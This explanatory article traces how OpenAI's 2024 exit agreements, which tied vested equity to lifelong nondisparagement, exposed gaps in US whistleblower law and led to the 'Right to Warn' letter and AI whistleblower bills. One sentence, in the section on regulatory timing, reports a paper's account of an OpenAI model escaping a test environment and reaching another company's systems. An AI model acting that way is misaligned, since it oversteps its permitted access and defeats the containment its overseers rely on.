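# How the 2024 OpenAI nondisclosure controversy led to federal AI whistleblower bills

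## Whistleblower law and secrecy agreements before May 2024

In May 2024 press reports revealed that OpenAI was making departing employees give up equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within four months AI employees had published an open letter, whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and senators had begun inquiries and held a hearing. On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes it as a bipartisan bill to protect people who report violations or security weaknesses at AI companies.

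Most of the contract terms in this story were common ones, and the weaknesses in the law were older than the company.

### The contracts

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. Technology companies commonly ask engineers to sign one when they join, usually to protect trade secrets. A training method, for example, is most valuable while competitors lack it. American law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a signed NDA is an easy step to prove in court.

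A nondisparagement clause goes further than an NDA because it forbids criticising the other party, even with true or public facts. If a former employee reads her old company's published safety report and writes that she finds it careless, she has disclosed nothing confidential and so has not broken an NDA, but she has broken a nondisparagement clause. Such clauses are ordinarily used in settling disputes, where each side wants to know that the other will not continue the dispute in the press.

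A release of claims, a signed document in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue the employer, is also meant to settle disputes. In exchange, the employer normally pays severance that the employee would not otherwise receive. Some employers have asked for more, and National Law Review describes a company that paid separation money only to people who signed a release stating that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC treated the demand as an unlawful obstacle to whistleblowing, and the company settled.

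Vested equity is a share in a company's value that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for an agreed period. Staff of a listed company can sell theirs on the stock market, but staff of a private company mostly have to wait until the company arranges a sale, which gives the company leverage over them after they leave. At OpenAI, the equity took the form of units in a holding company. The exit agreement (the papers OpenAI asked departing staff to sign) put those units at stake, whereas other employers would more often have offered new money.

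### What the law protected, and whom

By default, a private employer in the United States may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. A whistleblower therefore needs a statute that makes her report a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger for which her employer may not punish her. Congress has passed these statutes sector by sector, and by early 2024 it had passed none for AI. Luskin lists statutes for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

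Suppose that, before May 2024, an engineer at a private AI company in California ran tests that persuaded her a new model was dangerous, for example because it gave real help to someone planning an attack on a water system. Her managers intended to release it anyway. Nobody was breaking the law, because no law required the company to test for this danger or withhold the model. She had signed an NDA, and she wanted to warn someone in government and keep her job.

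Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. In *Lawson v. FMR*, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that Congress included whistleblowers because employees are often "the only firsthand witnesses to the fraud" in complex securities cases. The act's text, which the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration reproduces in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, allows an employee to report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or her own supervisor. If the company retaliates, she can win back her job, her lost pay with interest and her legal costs. No agreement can waive these rights, including a release she signs on leaving.

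The Act also does not require an employee to prove a violation. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018), she needs only a reasonable belief, which investigators judge against her training and experience. She does not have to name any law, and she is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake.

None of this applies to the engineer, for two reasons. The first is that the Act covers only companies with publicly traded securities or a duty to file reports with the SEC, and their consolidated subsidiaries and contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in early 2024. A private AI company that works for a listed one might count as its contractor, but OSHA's guide limits that coverage to reports about conduct by or on behalf of the listed company.

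The other reason the Act would not protect her is the subject of her report, and this would apply even at Google or Meta, which are publicly listed. The Act covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders, but not reports that a model is dangerous. Her report could qualify if she also believed that the company had lied to investors or paying customers about the danger, since wire fraud is not limited to fraud on shareholders. Even then, the Act would protect what she reported about the lie, but not what she reported about the danger itself.

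The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, offers whistleblowers more generous terms than Sarbanes-Oxley but covers fewer people. It pays awards to people whose information leads to successful SEC cases. These awards totaled over $1.5 billion by 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Bipartisan SEC Whistleblower Reform Bill*. The Act also bans retaliation. According to the ABA Journal, a dismissed whistleblower can go straight to federal court under Dodd-Frank, has at least six years to do so and can recover double back pay, while under Sarbanes-Oxley she must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover only her actual losses.

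Dodd-Frank's protection is narrow because the U.S. Code defines a whistleblower as someone who provides "information relating to a violation of the securities laws to the Commission". For some years lower courts disagreed about whether the law's ban on retaliation also covered employees who had complained only inside the company. Paul Somers was a vice president of the property company Digital Realty Trust from 2010 to 2014. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he lost his job after reporting possible securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. On 21 February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. According to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the Court held that the anti-retaliation provision does not extend to a person who has not reported a securities violation to the SEC.

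The ruling did limited harm to employees of listed companies, because those who reported internally could still rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees of private companies usually had no other protection. An engineer who reported a dangerous model to her manager first, as most employers ask, had no Dodd-Frank protection if the manager then fired her. Going to the SEC first would not have helped either, because a dangerous model is not in itself a breach of securities law. The ban on securities fraud does cover private companies' share sales, but she would have needed evidence that somebody had misled investors.

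The SEC (2011) adopted Rule 21F-17, which covers confidentiality agreements, as one of seventeen rules implementing the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme. The rules took effect on 12 August 2011. Under paragraph (a), "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation", including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality ..." (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The paragraph makes an exception for certain agreements that protect a lawyer's work for a client.

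The rule applies to any "person", so it covers AI companies whose shares are not publicly traded. It forbids "any action to impede" reports to the SEC, so an agreement that discourages them can violate the rule even if the company never sues anyone over it. The SEC told Grassley that by 30 April 2023 it had filed 23 enforcement actions alleging such obstruction. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It gives an engineer no right to tell the Department of Energy or a journalist that a model is dangerous.

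The remaining federal protection concerns documents the engineer might take with her. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity to the criminal code, using text that Leahy and Grassley had proposed in a Senate amendment, *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret*. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity applies to any suspected violation, not only to crimes as people sometimes say, but it doesn't cover the engineer because she suspects none.

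This immunity protects an employee who suspects a violation from liability under trade-secret law, but on its face it does not prevent the company from firing her or suing her for breaching the NDA. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. An employer that leaves it out loses only the chance to recover extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that employee over trade secrets.

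California law was broader in one respect. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protected private-sector employees who reported a suspected violation of almost any law or regulation to a government agency or a supervisor. The employee still had to suspect a violation, however. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds the same limit in most states, with New York as the exception.

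So the engineer has no clear protection anywhere, in nearly every case because the statutes protect reports of illegality and she is reporting a danger. By contrast, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law.

There is a case for protecting private engineers only when they report illegal conduct, even though civil servants are also protected when they report dangers. A company can find out in advance what the law forbids, but danger is a matter of judgement. An employer may fear that any worker who loses an argument about a product will call it dangerous and become hard to dismiss. Sayidali and colleagues respond that the danger standard is decades old and that courts have managed to apply it. Their stronger argument, which I think is the decisive one in this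 field, is about timing.

If lawmakers have not yet regulated a technology, its worst risks are likely to involve no violation of the law. One paper gives a later example: in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. With enough ingenuity, she might have tied her warning to a fraud or a regulatory breach, but few people would risk their careers on that.

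### Grassley's record before 2024

Senator Grassley, who introduced the 2025 bill, had worked on whistleblowing for more than four decades. In *Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate speech for the 25th anniversary of the 1989 Act, Grassley (2014) traced his interest to Ernie Fitzgerald, whom he met while serving in the House. Fitzgerald had disclosed that the Air Force's C-5 transport aircraft was $2.3 billion over budget. The Air Force fired him, and he waited 12 years for reinstatement.

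Grassley's best-known whistleblower law applies to private companies. The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War and lets a private person sue a contractor who has cheated the government, on the government's behalf, and keep part of the money recovered. Congress revived the Act in 1986 with amendments that Grassley wrote, according to his office, to empower private-sector whistleblowers. Grassley said in 2014 that the modern Act had recovered over $40 billion. It would not have helped the AI engineer unless her employer was defrauding the government, but it gave Grassley an early success with the idea that employees can police an industry better than outside officials can.

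Fitzgerald's case also led Grassley to oppose secrecy agreements. In the spring of 1987, the Defense Department asked Fitzgerald to sign a nondisclosure form covering "classifiable" information, which included anything the government might later classify. Grassley responded with what he calls the anti-gag rider, a condition in spending bills that barred the government from spending money to enforce any nondisclosure agreement that interfered with a person's right to inform Congress. In the speech he says the rider passed in December 1987, but in a letter to the attorney general about FBI nondisclosure forms, Grassley (2013) dated the original amendment to 1988. Congress renewed the rider annually and made it permanent law in 2012.

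The permanent version requires every federal nondisclosure agreement to include a set statement of the employee's rights, including the right to report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An NDA at a private AI company needed no such statement. The only comparable notice federal law required in those agreements was about trade secrets.

Grassley then spent a decade trying to make agencies comply. In May 2013 his office asked all 15 executive departments whether they had adopted the anti-gag statement. According to JD Supra, 11 had replied ten months later, ten of them incompletely, and he published grades: a B+ for the Treasury, eight Cs, two Ds, and failing marks for the four departments that had not answered. On 11 March 2024, shortly before the OpenAI story broke, Grassley (2024) wrote to inspectors general across the government, complaining of "a growing trend"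 of agencies omitting the statement and asking them to review every nondisclosure form they had.

Grassley had also tried to repair the securities laws. While *Digital Realty* was before the Supreme Court, his *Brief of Senator Charles Grassley as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* argued for Somers that Dodd-Frank protected people who reported inside their companies. After the Court disagreed, he turned to legislation. Johnson (2019), in *Bill Would Bridge Digital Realty Whistleblower Protection Gap*, describes a bill that Grassley introduced in September 2019 with one other Republican and two Democrats, two months after the House had passed a similar measure by 410 votes to 12. He tried again in March 2023 with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Neither bill had become law by May 2024, despite support from both parties.

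This history makes it harder to credit the OpenAI controversy with everything that followed. Grassley was already committed to the issue, had allies in the other party and had much of the legal text drafted, so he might eventually have turned to the AI industry without any scandal. But the history does not explain why he did so in 2024. When Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 August, he claimed to have "sounded the alarm about restrictive NDAs" for over a decade, and in support cited three documents from 2014 and 2017, all of which concern agreements involving federal agencies.

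## OpenAI's exit agreements and their disclosure in May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its superalignment team with him, left the company on 14 May 2024. The team worked on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Hetzner (2024) reported the next morning in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya* that the run of departures had raised questions about OpenAI's safety team.

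Sutskever wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans). Leike wrote only "I resigned". According to Business Insider, he then kept quiet until Friday morning, when he said that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Other members of the policy and safety teams who had left in the preceding months also kept quiet.

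On Friday, 17 May 2024, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. She wrote that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the NDA existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second story, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox posted several of them, so readers could check much of her account against the contracts.

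### How the contracts worked

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules for the holding company's units. By default, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three. An engineer who resigned after exactly three years had therefore earned 75% of her units. She lost the other 25%, as is normal at a start-up, but the dispute was about the units that had already vested.

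Under section 7.5(c) of the holding company's agreement, if the engineer did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days of leaving, those earned units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective the day she left. She might also have to return money the holding company had already paid her.

An engineer who noticed this when she first received units had little reason to worry. The section did not mention criticism, and although signing a release would stop her from suing OpenAI, most people who leave a job don't plan to sue.

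She learned the other terms when she resigned. A redacted set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) begins with a separation letter that repeats the deadline: "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested units. In the contract she then had to sign, titled "General Release", the employee gives up almost every claim she might have against OpenAI, including claims over retaliation for whistleblowing, except where the law forbids her to waive them.

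The same contract also contains promises about the future. In clause 14, she agrees not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date, which is why Piper described it as lifelong. It is slightly narrower than a ban on all criticism. A critical newspaper article would clearly breach it, but a private complaint to a friend is unlikely to be calculated to harm the company's reputation.

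She promises in clause 12 to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, which is defined broadly enough to include its policies, staffing and "philosophies". If OpenAI establishes that she has broken either promise, clause 11 entitles it to recover her units, damages and its legal fees.

In return, OpenAI promised in Clause 1 only that the employee "will retain all equity Units" vested by the day she left, which she had already earned. The holding company's agreement made a release compulsory, and OpenAI put the nondisparagement clause inside that release.

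Piper's statement that former staff could not even acknowledge the NDA needs some qualification. In the redacted version, clause 10 requires the employee to keep the contract's "terms and monetary settlement amount" secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. It does not expressly forbid her to say that she signed an agreement. Vox posted three versions of the exit papers, and other versions may have been stricter. The distinction between acknowledging the agreement and disclosing its terms would have mattered little in practice, because a former employee who told a reporter "I can't criticise them, I signed a promise" would already have revealed one of the terms.

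Under clause 5, nothing in the contract prevents the employee from giving information to a state or federal agency or taking part in its investigation. But she waives any money she might recover from such a case, which became an issue in the later complaint to the SEC. The contract has no similar exception for speaking voluntarily to a member of Congress, the right that Grassley's anti-gag rider protected for federal employees.

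### Deadlines and share sales

The holding company's agreement gave people 60 days, but OpenAI often gave them much less. Under clause 24, the release was void unless the employee signed it within seven days, and Vox found this limit in two cases it reviewed. When one employee Vox interviewed asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". The email added that this was true for everyone and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

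Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most former employees signed the exit agreements.

After one former employee who did not sign found a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his units. In its new papers, it instead warned him that he would not be eligible for "future tender events" unless he signed. These were occasional sales in which OpenAI let current and former staff sell their units for cash. One such sale in February 2024 had valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

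Exclusion from these sales could be almost as bad as cancellation. Section 7.2 of the holding company's agreement forbids members to transfer units without the company's consent, so an excluded owner could not simply find a private buyer. He could hold units worth perhaps millions of dollars on paper and be unable to cash them in indefinitely. Vox also found clauses giving the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a sale, and others allowing it to reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it fired. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise never to cancel vested equity and still have punished former employees who refused to sign, by excluding them from sales.

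Four executives signed the documents that made up this arrangement. Altman signed the holding company's papers on 10 April 2023, and Piper recalls a signature page with three signatures, all Altman's. Jason Kwon, then general counsel and later chief strategy officer, signed the separation letter with Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release containing the nondisparagement clause.

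### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the open letter of June 2024, said he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the exit agreement. Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed having to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum of money.

Kokotajlo discussed the cost on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with people who work on AI safety. A user called simeon_c had suggested that funders might repay some of what he had lost, partly to encourage others to refuse. Kokotajlo answered that he was unsure how to value the equity, but that it "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to another user that this percentage was of a total that included the equity, as if a family with $15 had given up another $85.

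By that estimate, the units were worth between five and six times everything else the family owned. Some accounts put their value at nearly $2 million, which would put the family's other wealth at about $350,000. Kokotajlo gave no figure in the discussion, so the $2 million value remains unconfirmed.

The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still bound him after he left. But by refusing to sign the exit agreement, he kept the right to give his opinion of the company and to criticise what was already public. "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet", he wrote, and he was not certain that the sacrifice had been worth it.

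Because the clause was lifelong, an employee had to decide, perhaps within a week, how much being able to criticise OpenAI at any time in the future was worth to her. She could estimate the value of her units, but she could not know what the company would do in five years, or whether she would be one of the few people able to explain why it was dangerous. Kokotajlo felt strongly enough about the company's direction to be willing to give up his units to keep a right he might never use, but most of his colleagues understandably did not do the same.

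OpenAI announced on 23 May that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. Under that policy, Kokotajlo kept the units he had expected to lose. He had decided not to sign before the announcement, when the only documents he had indicated that he would lose the units if he refused.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions before her first story appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity", and added that the company would not do so if people refused to sign a release or a nondisparagement agreement. Piper's sources close to OpenAI said they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

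Altman responded on X on Saturday 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said should never have been in any document. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also wrote that a team had been correcting the standard papers for about a month, and that any worried former employee could contact him.

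Kwon gave staff a similar account in a message leaked to Vox. He said that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for the long delay. Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at the company's weekly meeting on 22 May.

Nothing in the reporting contradicts the claim that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested units, and Vox did not identify anyone whose units the company had cancelled. This is only a limited defense of OpenAI, because a threat to cancel units is meant to get people to sign, and an employer has no need to carry it out once they do.

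The claim that Altman did not know is harder to assess. He had signed the holding company's papers thirteen months earlier, and the agreement of that date contains the rule that cancels units after 60 days without a release. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Gizmodo concluded that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know". His signature alone does not establish that, because chief executives sign long contracts prepared by lawyers, and this rule is one paragraph in a document of more than fifty pages, mostly about taxes, profits and transfers. The signature does show that he had the rule in front of him and approved it, so if he did not know, he had either not read what he signed or forgotten it.

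The difficulty is greater for Kwon because the separation letter he signed is short and gives a separate paragraph to the requirement to sign a release in order to keep vested units. He could hardly have missed it if he read the letter. He may have meant that the team had only recently understood what the requirement did when combined with a nondisparagement clause, which would be a more believable mistake. But Vox dates one of the emails insisting on a signature within seven days to the spring of 2024, so other OpenAI staff were still pressing people to sign the papers at about the time the team was supposedly correcting them.

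Altman and Kwon both said that OpenAI had begun correcting the exit papers for future leavers about a month before Piper's story, although they were describing their own company's conduct. OpenAI's published statements do not mention any attempt before 17 May to notify people who had already signed.

### The release of former staff

Altman's first offer relied on former employees to come forward. Anyone who feared OpenAI's reaction would have had to write to its chief executive and say they wanted to be free to criticise the company.

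The notice of 23 May removed that obstacle. OpenAI addressed it to each former employee and shared it with current staff. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) directed readers to a full copy posted on X by Andrew Carr, a former employee. According to CNBC, OpenAI acknowledged in the notice that recipients might have heard they had to sign a release with a nondisparagement provision to keep their vested units. It said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also undertook not to enforce any other nondisparagement or nonsolicitation terms in their contracts (nonsolicitation terms usually bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues).

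In a separate statement, OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to disparage the employee. This exception is arguably reasonable, because someone who bargained for that promise might not want OpenAI to end the arrangement on its own.

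The exception could still matter a good deal, because the people who remained bound may have included some of the most senior and best informed. A departing employee would usually have needed a lawyer or bargaining power to obtain a mutual promise. OpenAI did not publish how many people remained bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported only that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

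Press accounts of the notice do not mention any release from the duty to keep company information confidential, so someone who knew of an unpublished safety problem was still not free to describe it in public. OpenAI also had not promised never to exclude people from share sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. That statement addressed a worry about people who join competitors, and it did not commit OpenAI to continuing the practice.

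### Whether OpenAI could have enforced the clauses

A court might well have refused to uphold the nondisparagement clause. Under American contract law, a promise is usually binding only if the person who makes it gets something in return, but departing employees received only units they had already earned.

OpenAI could have replied that the units had never been hers unconditionally. The holding company's agreement had always required a release, so letting her keep the units after she signed gave her something she would otherwise have lost. This is a serious defense of the release but a much weaker one of the nondisparagement clause, because section 7.5(c) requires only "a general release of claims". An employee could have signed a one-page document giving up her right to sue, delivered it within 60 days and argued that she had met the section's requirements. OpenAI's case would then have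 depended on whether her individual grant agreement, which the separation letter also cites, required more.

Labour law offered another possible defence. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, ruled against severance agreements that stopped employees from criticising their employer or discussing the agreement's terms. But the ruling concerned workers' right to act together over their conditions of employment, and the law behind it does not cover supervisors. It might well not have protected a senior researcher who, acting alone, warned the public that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's lawyers had also written an exception into clauses 10 and 14 for any labour rights that an employee cannot waive, which would have made it harder to challenge the clauses as a whole.

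Under Clause 18, if a court struck out one provision of OpenAI's agreement, the others would survive. A company with such a clause risks little by including a promise that a court might not enforce, since at worst it loses only that promise.

OpenAI gave up most of the nondisparagement clauses six days after Piper's first story, so whether they were enforceable no longer mattered for most former staff. Until then, even a former employee with a good legal argument against the clauses had strong reasons to keep quiet.

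Suppose her units were worth $1 million and her lawyer put the chance of losing them at 10% if she criticised OpenAI in public. Her expected loss would be $100,000, before any legal fees, and she would gain nothing personally from speaking. The exit agreement also required disputes to go to private arbitration in San Francisco and the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which raised the cost further. A person with most of her family's wealth in one asset might reasonably refuse to take even a small risk with it.

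OpenAI also had less need to go to court than an employer enforcing an ordinary nondisparagement clause. Such an employer must bring a case, and may decide that the publicity is not worth it. OpenAI's affiliate kept the record of unit ownership and controlled every sale, so if a former employee refused to sign, it could treat her units as cancelled or exclude her from the next sale. She would then have had to bring the case herself. If she signed and later spoke out, OpenAI would have had to prove a breach to recover the units under clause 11, but it could have excluded her from a sale without proving anything.

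Secrecy made it harder for people to resist together. The employee could consult a lawyer but could not show the contract to a former colleague, so people with the same objection had no safe way to find each other and share the cost of a test case. In the discussion simeon_c began, one participant suggested funding such a case. A ruling against OpenAI would have reassured every former employee, whereas compensation would have helped only the few who had refused to sign.

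Another participant had met many people who shared almost nothing about an organisation because they were unsure what their agreements allowed. A third disagreed about NDAs in general. He had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and found them reasonable, but he considered nondisparagement agreements "way more problematic". These are the impressions of people close to the field, and nobody had surveyed OpenAI's former staff.

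It is uncertain how much of former employees' silence in May 2024 was caused by the exit agreement. Leike criticised the company three days after leaving, hours before the agreement became widely known. Kokotajlo said little at first, even though he had never signed the nondisparagement clause. He was still bound by his original confidentiality agreement, had not decided what he wanted to say and was, he wrote, "a bit scared of media attention".

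## The "right to warn" letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former staff from their nondisparagement clauses, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to let staff warn outsiders about dangerous technology and to stop using contracts and equity to keep employees quiet.

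### Who signed it

Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Seven gave their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind after an earlier job at Anthropic. The other six signed anonymously. All were from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Kokotajlo said the current employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times story by Kevin Roose reprinted by the NZ Herald.

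Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, and Russell was a professor at Berkeley.

Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Ziegler had worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 on techniques that later went into ChatGPT. He said he had not been afraid to speak up inside the company then, but he now worried that the race to sell the technology was pushing OpenAI and its competitors to disregard the risks. He wanted all the leading companies to act and was "less interested in scolding OpenAI". Nanda wrote, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or Anthropic and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

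OpenAI's exit agreement had nonetheless helped bring the group together. Kokotajlo said that after Vox's story, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered him free legal help. Kokotajlo said he recommended Lessig to other people who contacted him. A week after the letter, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees. Roose also credited the departures of Sutskever and Leike with prompting other former employees to speak out.

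Kokotajlo told Roose that the units he had been ready to lose were worth about $1.7 million, while other accounts put their value at nearly $2 million.

### The argument for protecting employees

The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to people losing control of AI systems, which they thought could cause human extinction. Their case for protecting employees depends on who knows about the risks and who is free to talk about them, not on how likely extinction is.

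The signatories began by arguing that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't, such as what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They said the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. They wrote that the companies also had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they did not trust special corporate structures to overcome those incentives. They gave no example, but OpenAI was a recent one. A nonprofit board controlled the company, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days and most of the board left.

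The signatories argued that employees would be among the few people able to hold AI companies to account until governments could supervise those companies effectively. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. The signatories said ordinary whistleblower law would not help enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

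Hilton gave a hypothetical example involving OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which he considered well drafted. If the team responsible had too little time to finish the tests, OpenAI might be breaking a public commitment without breaking any law. An employee who noticed could complain only to the company, and the public would have no good way to find out.

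Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, which tests AI models, had signed the exit agreement. She wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the main obstacles to criticising AI companies, because they cover anything a person has observed on the inside. This supports the signatories' emphasis on confidentiality. But she also listed the companies' informal power over people who work with them and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts, and new contracts would not remove either.

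The legal premise is easier to dispute. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn said that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions, which limit an employer's freedom to dismiss people. Kohn thought these should cover an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact", even if nobody had broken the law. But courts often require the public policy to come from an existing statute or constitution, which is hard to show for an unregulated technology. In addition, Kohn was discussing warnings to the authorities, while the signatories wanted to be able to warn the public.

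Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the Times story. He had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft replied at the time that the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

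Platformer suggested that the charges may "feel so thin" because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This is plausible in Kokotajlo's case, since the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him. But outsiders cannot test the explanation, because an employee who knew something alarming would say as little as one who knew nothing.

CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University centre, criticised the signatories for writing about their contracts instead of the dangers. Nanda, at least, wanted companies to guarantee the right to warn before he had anything to warn about. Leaving out the dangers would be a serious failing in an accusation, but he did not intend the letter as one.

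### The four principles

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained the principles one by one. He defined confidential information as anything a company has not made public. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are the part of that information a competitor could use to copy the company's systems.

Suppose an engineer was leaving OpenAI in April 2024, and believed that her managers had cut short the safety tests on a new model.

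**No penalty for criticism.** Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The engineer could have kept her units without signing a nondisparagement clause, and could have written that OpenAI's published safety report was careless. The principle protects only criticism about risk, so a company could still forbid her to criticise its pay.

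OpenAI's promises in May had covered much of this, but "hindering" a benefit would also include excluding a critic from share sales. Saunders pointed out that OpenAI had not ruled that out. He had signed the exit agreement, and he told TIME that because of the interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". He testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

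The sales already favoured current employees. In at least two of them, former employees could sell up to $2 million of units and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quotes.

Lessig thought California law already barred OpenAI from taking back equity. He told Gazetteer SF that the state treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to make a departing employee sign a nondisparagement agreement. Even if he was right, without the principle the engineer would have had to prove it in court.

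Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Through this channel, the engineer could have reported the unfinished tests to all three without giving her name or showing that anyone had broken a law. Saunders wanted outsiders to receive such reports at the same time as the board, so that someone without a conflict of interest could judge them. The independent organisation would keep the details secret but could announce that it had received several reports and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

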